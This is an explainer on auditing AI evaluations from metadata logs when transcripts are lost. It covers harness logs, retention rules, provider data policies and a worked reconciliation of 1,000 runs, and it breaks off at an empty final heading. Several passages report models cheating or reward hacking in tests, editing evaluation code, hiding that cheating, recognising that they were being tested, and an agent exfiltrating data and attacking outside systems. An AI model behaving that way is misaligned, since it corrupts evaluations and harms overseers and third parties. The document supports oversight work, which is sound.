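# Auditing AI evaluations from metadata logs when the transcripts are missing

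## What records does an AI evaluation leave behind?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers, government institutes and independent laboratories run these tests on new models, and the scores inform decisions about whether to release a model and under what restrictions. An audit of an evaluation is a check, usually by someone who did not run it, that the reported score follows from what happened. The most useful record for an auditor is the transcript, which contains the instructions, the model's messages and recorded reasoning, the commands it issued and their results. Sometimes the transcript was deleted or never kept, and the auditor has to work from metadata logs, which hold structured facts about each test (its time, the model version, the settings, the score) but not its content. How much an auditor can establish from these logs depends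 first on which records exist and who wrote them.

### One run, from launch to published score

Suppose a company wants to know whether its model can break into a practice server and find a password hidden there. The model can use tools, meaning it can run commands on a computer as well as answer in text. An evaluation run is one attempt by one model at one such problem under fixed settings. The software that conducts the run, called the harness, gives the model its task and tools, runs it and scores the outcome. The choice of harness can change a score substantially. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common format for evaluation results, cites the example of the model LLaMA 65B. Evaluators reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for it on the same knowledge test, MMLU, because they used different harnesses.

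The first record is usually a ticket requesting the test, which an engineer opens and a manager approves before the run. At launch, the company's job scheduler records which machine took the job and when. A careful organisation also adds the run then to a run register, a list of every run launched, which it keeps whether or not the results survive. The harness opens its own log file and starts a sandbox, an isolated computer on which the model can run commands safely.

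The harness then sends the instructions to the model, often over the internet to a provider that hosts it and counts the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for billing. The model replies with some text and a command. The harness runs the command and sends back the output, and the model replies again. Each pass through this loop lengthens the transcript and also adds to the provider's usage count, the network's list of connections, and the practice server's log, all of which are kept outside the harness.

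When the model submits the password or reaches a limit, the harness records the score, the end time and the token total. Someone averages the scores from many runs and publishes the average. If the company later releases the model, it should write a deployment record of which version it made available, to whom, when and with which safeguards on. When anybody later opens, exports or deletes the files, the storage system may add a line to an access log, which records who or what read, queried, exported or deleted data or used a model.

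An invented entry from the metadata log of this run might look as follows.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| run_id | r-4471 | Identifier that other records can cite |
| started_at | 2026-03-12 14:02:07 UTC | When the harness began the run |
| ended_at | 2026-03-12 14:39:51 UTC | When the run stopped |
| task | hidden-password-18, v3 | The problem, and which version of it |
| model | example-model-2026-02 | The exact model version |
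| temperature | 1.0 | How much randomness goes into the model's choice of words |
| harness_commit | 9f3c1e2 | The version of the harness code |
| token_limit | 2,000,000 | The most tokens the run could use |
| tokens_used | 1,359,345 | Tokens read and written, over all passes of the loop |
| tool_calls | 61 | Number of times the model used a tool |
| stop_reason | answer submitted | Why the run ended |
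| score | 1 | Pass (0 would be a fail) |

The transcript of the same run would start with the instruction to find the password, followed by the model's messages and the content and output of each of its 61 tool calls. A reader could tell from it whether the model broke into the server or found the password in a file that the test's designers had left in the open.

Real metadata is often much less complete than this. Batzner and colleagues gathered published results for more than 22,000 models in 31 reporting formats and measured how often each field had a value. Every format included the model's name. When each format counted equally, on average only 23% of entries included the temperature and 27% included the platform that served the model. When each entry counted equally, 98% lacked the platform. The platform matters because the same model can give different results when different providers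 serve it. Many of these entries come from papers and leaderboards, so a laboratory's internal logs are probably more complete, but an auditor cannot assume they will contain all twelve fields above.

### Who writes which record

The harness writes the richest records, and the evaluator controls them. They alone connect a particular problem with a particular score.

A model provider keeps its own usage and billing records, which typically show which account called which model, when, and how many tokens each call used. They do not show which test the calls belonged to or whether the model passed, unless the customer labelled the calls.

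Infrastructure records are even cruder. A scheduler can show that a machine worked for 38 minutes, a firewall can show that it connected to a certain address, and a storage system can show that a file of a certain size appeared and later disappeared. These systems don't distinguish evaluations from other work, but they keep adding entries even if the evaluator forgets to save anything.

People write some of the records, such as approvals, tickets and exceptions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that organisations log three kinds of human decision alongside technical events. Approvals authorise a step such as a deployment. Waivers permit a departure from the usual controls for a set time or scope. Attestations are statements that something is true, for example that an evaluation was complete. Each entry records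 the person responsible, the reason, and references to supporting documents.

Outside parties hold the remaining records. If the model contacted someone else's website or server, the owner's logs may record the visit. The evaluator usually cannot edit those logs and may not know they exist.

An audit trail is the linked set of these records, from which an outsider can retrace what was run, changed, accessed and deleted. Linking the records is the hard part. Ojewale and colleagues describe an imagined bank whose mortgage chatbot gives a customer unsuitable advice. Months later, the bank's reviewers need to know which model version was live that day, with which settings and on whose approval, and they find the answers scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The researchers propose recording a small set of common fields for every event: an event number, the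 time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, and shared identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. If the evaluation and deployment entries use the same model identifier, an auditor can check whether customers got the version that passed the test. Ojewale and colleagues also want the deployment record to cover the active safety layers, the scope of the release (a pilot or everyone), and who has authority to change the system or roll it back.

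### Where metadata ends and the transcript begins

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) uses "log" for any record that arises from using an AI system, and distinguishes two parts of it. The transcript is the sequence of inputs (user messages and instructions) and outputs (model responses and tool calls). Metadata is the information around that sequence, such as timestamps, token counts, model names and task descriptions. This usage is likely to spread because the paper's contributors come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, from its American counterpart, from the research organisations METR, RAND and Meridian Labs, and from Princeton and Cambridge universities.

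Some records don't fit neatly into either transcripts or metadata. Dubois and colleagues list reasoning traces, tool outputs, raw calls to the model and sandbox events, such as file operations and network requests, as things a log may or may not include, depending on the set-up. UK AISI, in a case study of its own cybersecurity tests, counts the model's reasoning and the tool outputs as part of the transcript. An auditor who is told that the transcripts survive should therefore ask whether they include both. Tool outputs can matter a great deal because they can reveal problems that counts of tokens or tool calls would not. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, researchers discovered only later that error messages had exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested.

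### The Inspect log format

Inspect, UK AISI's open evaluation framework, divides its log files in much the same way. In Inspect, a "task" is a whole set of problems and a "sample" is one attempt at one of them, so an evaluation run corresponds to a sample. *Log Files*, UK AISI's user guide to the format, explains that Inspect writes a log for each task it evaluates, including tasks that fail or that a user interrupts. Each log has a header and, normally, a body of samples.

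The header is a metadata log. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the technical reference, lists its contents field by field:

- identifiers for the evaluation and for the launch, the time of creation, and a status (started, success, cancelled or error);
- the task's name and version, the dataset and the identifiers of its problems;
- the model, its generation settings, the type of sandbox, and the limits on messages, tokens, time and cost;
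- the versions of the installed software packages and of the evaluation's source code, with a "dirty" flag that warns of changes nobody had committed, in which case the version number does not fully identify the code that ran;
- the aggregate scores, the number of samples planned and completed, the start and end times, and the tokens used by each model.

The rest of an Inspect log consists of samples. Each sample contains the input, the target answer, the full message history, the model's output, the events in order, the scores, the timings, and any error or limit that stopped the run. Inspect can also produce a summary of each sample, which drops the messages and events but keeps the text of the input and target. A file of summaries therefore contains slightly more than metadata, but much less than a transcript.

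Even a full set of samples omits some data. By default, Inspect keeps the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that produced errors. It also limits a tool's output to 16 kilobytes unless the user changes the limit, so a long output may be truncated.

A log can exist without any samples. UK AISI's *inspect eval*, the reference for the launch command, lists a "no-log-samples" option that leaves samples out of Inspect's log file. The option is off by default, so somebody has to choose it. An auditor who finds a log with no samples can first check the sample-logging setting in the header. If logging was on, the samples were probably removed afterwards.

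When a user corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original value and adds the editor's name, the time and, if given, the reason. But the guide also shows users how to load a log, change it and write it back without having to record the change in its history. When a user retries a failed evaluation, Inspect creates a new file under the same task identifier and reuses the samples that had already finished, so the number of files can exceed the number of evaluations, and the same sample can appear in two files.

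One candidate for a run register is the manifest that Inspect can write, which collects the headers of all the logs in a directory. It covers only the logs present when someone generates it, so it omits any deleted earlier. The launch command can also print a short record with the launch identifier and the location of the logs. An organisation could start a register by sending this record to a separate store at every launch.

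### Unaltered, complete and true

A log is unaltered if nobody has changed or removed an entry since the system wrote it. It is complete if every event that belongs in it has an entry. It is true if its entries correctly describe what happened. A log can have one of these properties and lack another, and most of the difficulty in auditing from metadata comes from confusing them.

An unaltered log can be incomplete. Ojewale and colleagues protect their audit trail by storing a hash with each entry, a short code computed from that entry and the previous hash. An auditor can recompute the hashes to detect later changes. This establishes, in their words, that the timeline is "complete relative to the stored log". If a researcher launches a run from a laptop that isn't connected to the logging system, the run is never logged, and every check still passes.

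Gaps also arise when nobody means to hide anything. Dubois and colleagues advise analysts to remove incomplete runs when building a database of logs, and did so in their own worked example. This is sensible for their purpose, but an auditor who received only the cleaned database would see no sign of the missing runs. Inspect's sample total is the number planned, so an evaluation that an operator stopped early could look finished to software reading the header. A newer field gives the number of samples that the log resolved, but logs from older versions lack it.

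A complete log can still mislead readers about what happened. UK AISI's case study covered nine models on 71 cybersecurity problems with ten attempts at each, for a total of 6,390 runs, all with transcripts and scores. One model, called B4, had a large group of failed runs about 800 messages long. The researchers examined them and found that 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", mostly sent through the tool for submitting answers. B4 had not engaged with the problem in at least 30% of its attempts. The scores correctly recorded that B4 had not found the passwords, but the runs did not support treating those failures as a measure of its skill. The researchers could identify the unusual runs from message counts, which are metadata, but they needed the transcripts to establish that the runs were refusals.

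Batzner and colleagues found a similar case when they reran some published tests. In the official records for one reasoning benchmark, the open model Pythia had empty answers and scores of zero. In the rerun, it produced answers and its scores were low but above zero. The original zeros looked like wrong answers but were apparently caused by a fault in how the model had been served.

Settings can mislead in the same way. UK AISI set reasoning to "high" for all the reasoning models in its study, but the token counts showed that two of them, both from the same developer, hardly reasoned at all. A metadata log with only the setting would have accurately recorded what the evaluators requested, but an auditor would have been wrong to infer from it how the models worked.

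## Why are transcripts deleted or never kept?

A transcript may be missing because a system deleted it on schedule, a person decided to delete it, the harness never recorded it, or nobody can find where it is stored. An auditor should try to establish early which of these happened, because each leaves different evidence and because a mislaid transcript could still turn up and contradict the audit.

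### Deleted on schedule

Many organisations set a retention period for each kind of file, and software deletes the file when the period ends. Deletion depends on a file's age, not its content, so if the period is 90 days, every transcript older than that is gone and every newer one survives. An auditor can compare this pattern with the written policy and the storage system's settings. If the transcript of one run from March is missing while those from the runs before and after it survive, the loss must have another cause.

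Cost often determines how long a company keeps its logs. According to Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach*, the people who set this period usually work in engineering or cost control and are responsible for spending, not investigations. To save money, they shorten storage periods, keep only a sample of common entries and stop collecting data they consider repetitive. Cost is probably a weaker reason to delete evaluation transcripts, since the text of even a long run takes up only a few megabytes. But a company that applies one rule to all its logs will delete the transcripts with the rest.

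Test machines are kept for even less time. A harness typically starts a clean sandbox for each run and destroys it afterwards, so that nothing left over from one run can affect the next. Any files the model created are deleted with the sandbox unless the harness copied them out first. OpenAI also deletes the data in its hosted containers when they expire, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a 30-day limit for the containers in which its models run code.

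An auditor often cannot rebuild the test machine exactly to repeat the run. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that no agent benchmark in its sample fully disclosed its harness. The main reason was that the developers identified the test machine by a label, which they can later attach to a different version. A hash of the machine's contents would always have identified the same version.

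### Deleted by decision

OpenAI keeps data from its hosted evaluation tool until the customer deletes it, and Anthropic does the same with session transcripts from Managed Agents, its service for running AI agents. If a transcript is missing from one of these services, a person or a script probably deleted it. A good access log shows which account deleted it and when, but not why. The person might have been tidying up, complying with a contract or hiding an embarrassing result, and the auditor will probably need a ticket, an approval or an interview to find out which.

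A confidentiality agreement may have required an outside evaluator to delete the transcripts. Such agreements commonly require the recipient to return or destroy the other party's material when the work ends, and an agreement with an AI developer can include the model's outputs in that material. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. These treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require OpenAI's written approval before publication. The excerpts do not include a requirement to destroy material, so it is unclear how often evaluators have to do so.

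OpenAI sets deletion terms in other work. Its *Professional Services Security Measures* requires subcontractors that store customer data on their own systems to submit a plan at least 15 days beforehand, stating how long they will keep the data and how they will delete it. An auditor who is told that a contract required the transcripts to be destroyed should ask to see the clause and ask the developer whether it kept its own copy.

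### Never recorded

Some transcripts are missing because the harness never recorded them, so there is no deletion to investigate. The usual sign is a run that appears in the scheduler's log or the provider's bills, with no record of a transcript file being created. This can happen because an operator switched logging off, as Inspect's "no-log-samples" option allows, or because the evaluator wrongly assumed that the model provider would have a copy.

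Under zero data retention, a model provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them, with some exceptions. OpenAI has given this arrangement to outside evaluators "where needed". The harness still receives every reply, so an evaluator can save complete transcripts. But if the harness fails to save a transcript, the provider will usually have no copy to replace it.

The exceptions vary. The table below summarises the terms in late 2026 at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's cloud service. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* sets out the rules for its service, which also hosts other companies' models.

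| Provider | How zero data retention works | What the provider may still keep |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The customer requests it. Anthropic then stores no prompts or responses after replying. | Everything sent to or from its most capable models (Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their updates) for 30 days, unless Anthropic authorises an exception; flagged content for up to 2 years; batch jobs for 29 days; anything the law requires |
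| OpenAI | OpenAI must approve it. Prompts and responses then stay out of the abuse-monitoring logs, which otherwise last up to 30 days. | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material; data in ineligible services, including batch jobs and hosted evaluations, until the customer deletes them; content from models that OpenAI excludes from the arrangement for a particular customer, after written notice |
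| Google Cloud | It depends on the model and the contract. | For most Google models, suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, though customers with a master agreement are exempt by default; for advanced Anthropic and OpenAI models, all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, unless the model's provider approves an exemption |

Anthropic lets customers with zero data retention use most features that the arrangement doesn't cover. Data sent through those features can be retained, so the provider may have a transcript even when the customer believes none was kept. An auditor should therefore ask which features the harness used. Many of these copies last only about 30 days, so the auditor has to request them quickly. The provider may refuse, because it keeps some of them only to detect misuse.

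Zero data retention also does not affect most metadata. OpenAI's terms apply the arrangement to customer content but not to account, usage and billing data, which contain no content. An auditor should still be able to obtain evidence that the calls took place.

A transcript can also lack the model's raw reasoning from the start, because providers do not always send it to evaluators. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says the company gives evaluators reasoning traces when they need them to assess deception, deliberate underperformance or a model's awareness that it is being tested. METR and Apollo Research, another research organisation, have had this access since GPT-5. Evaluators without it can save at most a summary of the model's reasoning.

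### Recorded but not findable

Good security can make a transcript hard to find. To prevent leaks, METR (2026) lets only the researchers evaluating a model see its outputs, refers to each unreleased model by a codename such as "playful-panda", and makes a secret copy of its own code for each evaluation. Nothing suggests that METR has lost transcripts because of these measures, but an auditor who searched a similar archive for a model's commercial name might not find its transcripts. If the few people who knew the codename had left, their successors might sincerely report that no transcript existed.

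Other transcripts are held by a company that the auditor has not thought to ask. When a customer uses an Anthropic model through Amazon Bedrock, any retained data stay with Amazon, so a request to Anthropic will not produce them. Anthropic does handle the retained data for Claude Platform on AWS, the other way to use its models through Amazon's cloud, so the auditor needs to know which service the customer used. A legal commentary on Mondaq warns that a vendor may hold AI records under unclear access rights, and advises companies to secure the right to export and preserve them before a dispute arises. Encryption can also put transcripts out of reach. OpenAI is developing storage in which only the customer has the keys, and if the customer lost them, nobody could read the stored transcripts.

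A misplaced transcript, unlike one that nobody recorded, usually leaves traces, such as a file path in a log header or an entry in an access log. An auditor who finds such traces but no sign of deletion should report the transcript as "not found" and say where people looked.

### The case for deletion and its cost to investigators

Privacy is one serious reason companies delete transcripts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) points out that its customers handle financial records, health data and confidential business plans, and that letting a provider retain data can conflict with their obligations to the people they serve. A related principle, data minimisation, is that an organisation should keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. Both arguments are weaker for evaluations than for customer traffic, because most test tasks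 are invented and involve no real person's data.

Another argument for deleting evaluation transcripts is that they can contain hazardous content. Organisations that test for biological and cybersecurity risks sometimes use versions of a model without its usual safeguards, and the transcript of a successful run may contain working instructions for an attack. Access controls can fail, and a thief could steal any copy that is kept.

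The second reason is to keep test questions private. If a developer sees the questions, those questions may end up in its training data, and a later model could then score well by remembering the answers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without privacy for evaluators, it can be difficult to trust their results or their independence. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google long relied on contracts and on protocols under which it did not log outside evaluators' prompts. In the pilot that the paper describes, the model answered the questions inside a sealed computing environment. The evaluators, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the nonprofit AVERI, could not see the model's parameters. Google could not see the prompts or the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft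 used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. This protects the test, but it leaves any readable transcript with the evaluator, whose work an auditor would be checking.

When transcripts disappear, investigators lose evidence that can change an evaluation's result. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, in an evaluation that OpenAI discusses in its playbook. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Human reviewers then found that in some successful runs the model had reward hacked, exploiting a shortcut instead of doing the task. When METR excluded those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Without transcripts, METR would probably have kept the higher estimate.

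Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 shows why missing reasoning matters even when the rest of the transcript is kept. Apollo gave the model reason to believe that if it scored high, its developer might block its release or make it unlearn some abilities. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test, compared with none in a comparison condition. Its correct answers were therefore weaker evidence of how it would act elsewhere. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR called for investigators of such incidents to have complete transcripts or environments, according to The Decoder.

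Providers have begun to disagree about how much data retention is needed to detect misuse. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when somebody sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one will work. OpenAI accepts that some risks are visible only across interactions, but has a different approach. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns of misuse and send OpenAI a narrow safety signal. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure or, in the version with encrypted storage, on OpenAI's.

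Both designs can leave an auditor without the transcript. Anthropic will usually have deleted its copy before a dispute that starts months later, and under OpenAI's system the customer decides whether to share the content. Most of the arguments for deletion are arguments for letting fewer people see a transcript, and METR's practice suggests that an evaluator can severely restrict access without deleting anything. The risk of theft is the exception, because a stored transcript can be stolen even if few people are allowed to see it.

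### How common is the loss?

There appear to be no published figures on how often evaluation transcripts go missing, and the available evidence is about IT logs in general. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, an interview from July 2026, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes asking clients for logs after an employee has used AI tools without approval. Many times, the client has come back three days later to say that it can't find the logs, or that it never stored them even though it thought it did. The first records to disappear are usually the firewall's entries for connections to AI services. This is one responder's experience of companies already in trouble, so it shows that logs do go missing but can't be used to estimate how often.

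Dynatrace surveyed 450 senior IT leaders at large companies in 2026 and found that half of the organisations dropped or never collected an average of 86% of their logs. Dynatrace sells log-management tools, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Many of the discarded entries were probably repetitive, and the 86% figure is weak evidence of how often evaluation transcripts are lost, since they are fewer and more valuable.

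The closest figures for AI evaluations measure what evaluators publish. They don't show how many transcripts are gone, since a laboratory that publishes only a score may still have every transcript. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) checked 635 benchmarks for a set of documentation, and the median benchmark had only 10.7% of it. For 98.2% of nearly 50,000 model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so an auditor could rarely turn to a second evaluator's transcripts. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* scored papers on how fully they described how they ran their tests, and agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, against 0.66 for older kinds of benchmark. Agent benchmarks typically report only whether the model passed or failed, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). *Rollout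 Cards* (2026) proposes a standard for preserving records of agent runs so that others can recompute the scores after publication, which suggests that preservation is not yet routine.

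## What can the remaining records show, and what can they not?

Auditors can usually determine from metadata what an evaluator ran and with which settings, but they usually need the transcript to determine how the model behaved. The table below lists eleven questions an auditor might ask and the record that could answer each.

| Question | Record that could answer it | Can metadata settle it? |
|---|---|---|
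| Did a run take place, and when? | Run register, checked against the provider's usage log or the job scheduler | Usually |
| Which model version did it use? | Harness log, checked against the provider's usage log | Usually, if the name identifies one exact version |
| Which safeguards were on? | Harness and account settings for the test, deployment record for the release | Often |
| How many attempts did the evaluator make? | Run register and the provider's usage log | Usually, if the evaluator does not control both |
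| Who had access to the model or the results? | Access log | Down to an account, which several people may share |
| Does the published score follow from the logged ones? | The score of every run, with a record of exclusions and edits | Yes, if these survive |
| Did the model refuse? | Transcript | Rarely |
| Did the model cheat? | Transcript, including tool calls and outputs | Rarely |
| Did the model misread the task? | Transcript, including the full instructions | No |
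| Did the model recognise the test? | Transcript, including raw reasoning | No, and the transcript may not settle it either |
| Did the model give dangerous help? | Transcript, read by an expert | No |

### Questions that metadata can often settle

The best evidence that a run took place is a pair of matching entries from two organisations. If the evaluator's register and the provider's usage log both contain a session that began at 14:02 and used 1,359,345 tokens, the run almost certainly happened. Otherwise, the two organisations must have colluded, or somebody must have paid for calls to the model just to create the entry.

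The model version is harder to identify when a log contains only a general name. Some providers let customers use a name that points to whichever version is current, so the auditor has to work out from the date which version produced the response.

Safeguards can differ between the test and the release, so the auditor needs a record of both. UK AISI has run cybersecurity tests with the developers' cyber classifiers (filters meant to prevent misuse) switched off, to measure the most a model can do. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, these conditions do not reflect how the public gets the models. A score from such a test is weak evidence of how often the released product would help an attacker. The settings show whether a filter was switched on, but not whether it worked.

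The number of attempts matters because many scores depend on it. In its study of cybersecurity tests, UK AISI counted a problem as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Kirgis and colleagues, who studied customer-service agents, used a score that counts a task as passed only if the model succeeds in all five attempts. If a model has an even chance of passing each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it would meet UK AISI's standard with a probability of 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, and the five-out-of-five standard with a probability of 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. An evaluator who made thirty attempts and reported only the best ten could greatly inflate a score like UK AISI's, and the provider's usage log could show the other twenty.

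An auditor can check a published score by recomputing it from the scores of the individual runs. If the two figures differ, the evaluator may have made a legitimate correction. For example, Inspect has one command that excludes samples from a finished log's metrics and another that scores them as empty attempts. The auditor should ask which runs the evaluator excluded, and whether the evaluator made that decision before or after seeing the results.

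The scores can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several ways of scoring the same runs on tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark. A language model used as a judge passed 92.3% of the runs that the benchmark's own scoring had failed. It also passed all 11 runs in which human reviewers had confirmed that the agent committed to an action too early. An organisation that relied on the judge would have concluded that most of the runs the benchmark had failed were successes, so the metadata should name the scoring method.

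### Questions that need the transcript

Very different behaviour can leave the same metadata. Kirgis and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on τ-Bench Airline, in which a model plays an airline's customer-service agent. When they checked the transcripts of tasks in which the simulated customer pushed for something the airline's policy forbade, they found that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

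In metadata logs, a refusal usually looks the same as any other failure, but Inspect has an option, described in UK AISI's user guide, that logs refusals as warnings. These warnings are direct evidence of refusals. A lack of warnings is weaker evidence that there were no refusals, because somebody has to turn the option on, and it is unclear whether it would catch a model that submits its refusal as an answer.

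Runs in which a model cheats tend to look like successful runs. Kirgis and colleagues list coding agents that found the fix in a project's later version history, and others that changed the evaluation code to report a pass. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked attempted to cheat in some cybersecurity runs. It found the attempts with a language model that reviewed each run's reasoning and actions, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss cases.

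In the same research, the models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning, and when asked about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. If an evaluator kept only the model's reasoning or its own account of the run, an auditor could easily miss cheating that the commands would have revealed.

Whether the model recognised the test is probably the hardest question on the list. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined both whether models can tell an evaluation from real use and whether they tend to do so. A model might be able to tell if asked, yet never consider the question during a run. A token count doesn't help establish the ability or the tendency. Even with the transcripts, UK AISI could not be certain when an agent that acted against real people during a July 2026 test understood that its actions were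 real.

Metadata can't reliably show whether a model gave dangerous help. A 2,000-token reply might contain working instructions for making a poison or a lecture on laboratory safety, and the metadata would be identical. A flag from the provider's misuse filter is a clue, but tests of dangerous abilities are designed to look like misuse, so an auditor should expect many flags even when the model gave no useful help.

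### Clues in the metadata

Some values make one explanation of a run more likely but don't prove it. Suppose successful runs at the hidden-password problem usually take about 40 minutes, 60 tool calls and 1.3 million tokens. Each of the values below would then be unusual, and each has both an innocent and a worrying explanation.

| Type of record | Unusual value | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation |
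|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | The model passed after 40,000 tokens | It saw an efficient solution | It found the password in an exposed file, or remembered it from training |
| Run length | The run stopped after 90 seconds, with no score | The provider had an outage | An operator stopped the run because it was going badly |
| Number of tool calls | The model failed after 700 calls | The problem was hard, and the model kept trying new approaches | It sent hundreds of refusals through a tool, or the tool was broken |
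| Network destinations | The test machine contacted a public code-hosting site | The model downloaded a program it needed | It looked up a published solution, or attacked somebody outside the test |

Dubois and colleagues recommend using values like these to choose which transcripts to read. Their list includes runs that came close to a limit, successes with suspiciously few steps, and models that solved hard problems while failing easy ones. An auditor without transcripts can draw up the same list but has to follow it up in other records. For the run that stopped after 90 seconds, the auditor could check the provider's outage reports and the operator's command history.

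Whether a run is unusual depends on the other runs. In UK AISI's study, runs with fewer than 100 messages tended to be successes, so a short success was not suspicious. The researchers also checked for runs with fewer than two messages from the model, which would have suggested that the model had guessed correctly or that the grading was broken, and found none.

Patterns across many runs are more informative than a single odd value. Kirgis and colleagues looked for airline tasks on which fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded and on which the more capable models did relatively worse. Difficulty alone would explain the low success rate but not why better models did worse, so a fault in the task was more likely. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) likewise advises evaluators to suspect the task or the grader when a model scores 0% over many trials.

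The scores could show which tasks to suspect, but the researchers needed the transcripts and instructions to find out what was wrong. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy given to the agent. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score across 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. An auditor with only the scores could reasonably have called the 20.8% unreliable, but would have struggled to justify a better figure.

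Metadata can also make good work look suspect. *AgentLens* (2026) classed about 53% of the successful coding-agent runs it studied as efficient but atypical in their behaviour. A check that only compared a run's structure with the expected one would have marked all of these as weak. A high token count is also not a reliable sign of better work. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared models set to use more reasoning with the same models using little or none, and the extra reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 cases.

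Network destinations are probably the most useful of the four types of record in the table, because an evaluator can often say in advance which addresses a test should need. UK AISI discovered the July 2026 incident when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. This was reason enough to investigate, but the team had to review the agent's activity to learn what it had done.

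### A worked example with 1,000 runs

Suppose an evaluator publishes a pass rate of 62% for a new model, and an auditor wants to know how far to trust it. The evaluator supplies its run register, which lists 1,000 runs; a metadata log with a score for each run; the 800 surviving transcripts; and its deletion log, the part of the access log that covers deletions. The model's provider supplies a usage log with 1,012 sessions. In this example, the harness opens one session for each run and labels it with the run's identifier.

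The auditor now reconciles the records, comparing them entry by entry to find what each lacks.

1. **Register and usage log.** The auditor looks up each registered run in the usage log and checks that the start time, model version and token count agree. Comparing the totals would not be enough. If five registered runs had no session, there would be 17 unregistered sessions, yet the totals would still be 1,000 and 1,012. Here all 1,000 runs have a matching session, and 12 sessions are left over.
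2. **Register and transcripts.** Each transcript should belong to a different registered run. The auditor checks for duplicates, since a retry can leave two files for the same run, and for truncated files, by comparing the number of tool calls in each transcript with the number in the metadata log. All 800 transcripts are distinct and complete, so 200 runs have no transcript.
3. **Missing transcripts and deletion log.** For 150 of the 200, the deletion log gives a time and names the 90-day retention rule. The auditor confirms that these files were more than 90 days old when the system deleted them. The other 50 have no entry.
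4. **Search for the other 50.** The auditor looks for storage records of the files' creation, which would show that the transcripts once existed. In this case, the storage records for that period have themselves expired, and a search of the archives finds nothing.
5. **Scores.** The metadata log contains 620 passes among the 1,000 registered runs, which gives the published 62%.

These checks show that the 1,000 registered runs took place on the stated model version, that the published score follows from the logged scores, and that the retention rule accounts for 150 of the missing transcripts.

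The 12 unregistered sessions are grounds for suspicion because the evaluator may have left them out of the register when they went badly. But they might also be connection tests, retries after a lost connection, or a colleague's unrelated work on the same account. Token counts would help distinguish these, since a session of a few hundred tokens is probably a connection test, while one of a million tokens looks like a full attempt. The 12 sessions could not have changed the pass rate by much. If all were genuine attempts, the rate would be 61.3% (620 out of 1,012) if they all failed and 62.5% if they all passed. But if the evaluator had claimed that the model never attacked a system outside the test, one such attack in an unregistered session would make that claim false.

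The 50 unexplained losses are also suspicious, and the metadata for those runs may suggest a cause. If all 50 runs took place on the same machine on the same afternoon, a disk failure is likely. If the runs are spread over three months and nearly all were successes on the most dangerous tasks, an accident is much harder to believe. Either way, the auditor should call these transcripts "unexplained" rather than "deleted", because the records don't show that anybody deleted them.

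The auditor cannot know what the model did in any of the 200 runs that have no transcript, including the 150 whose missing transcripts are explained by the deletion log. The 12 unregistered sessions have no transcripts either, which brings the total with unknown content to 212. The auditor can use the 800 surviving transcripts to estimate what happened in the rest only by making an assumption about why the other transcripts are missing. Some runs may also be missing from both logs, for instance if somebody used another account or ran a copy of the model on a private machine.

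### What reading the transcripts added in UK AISI's study

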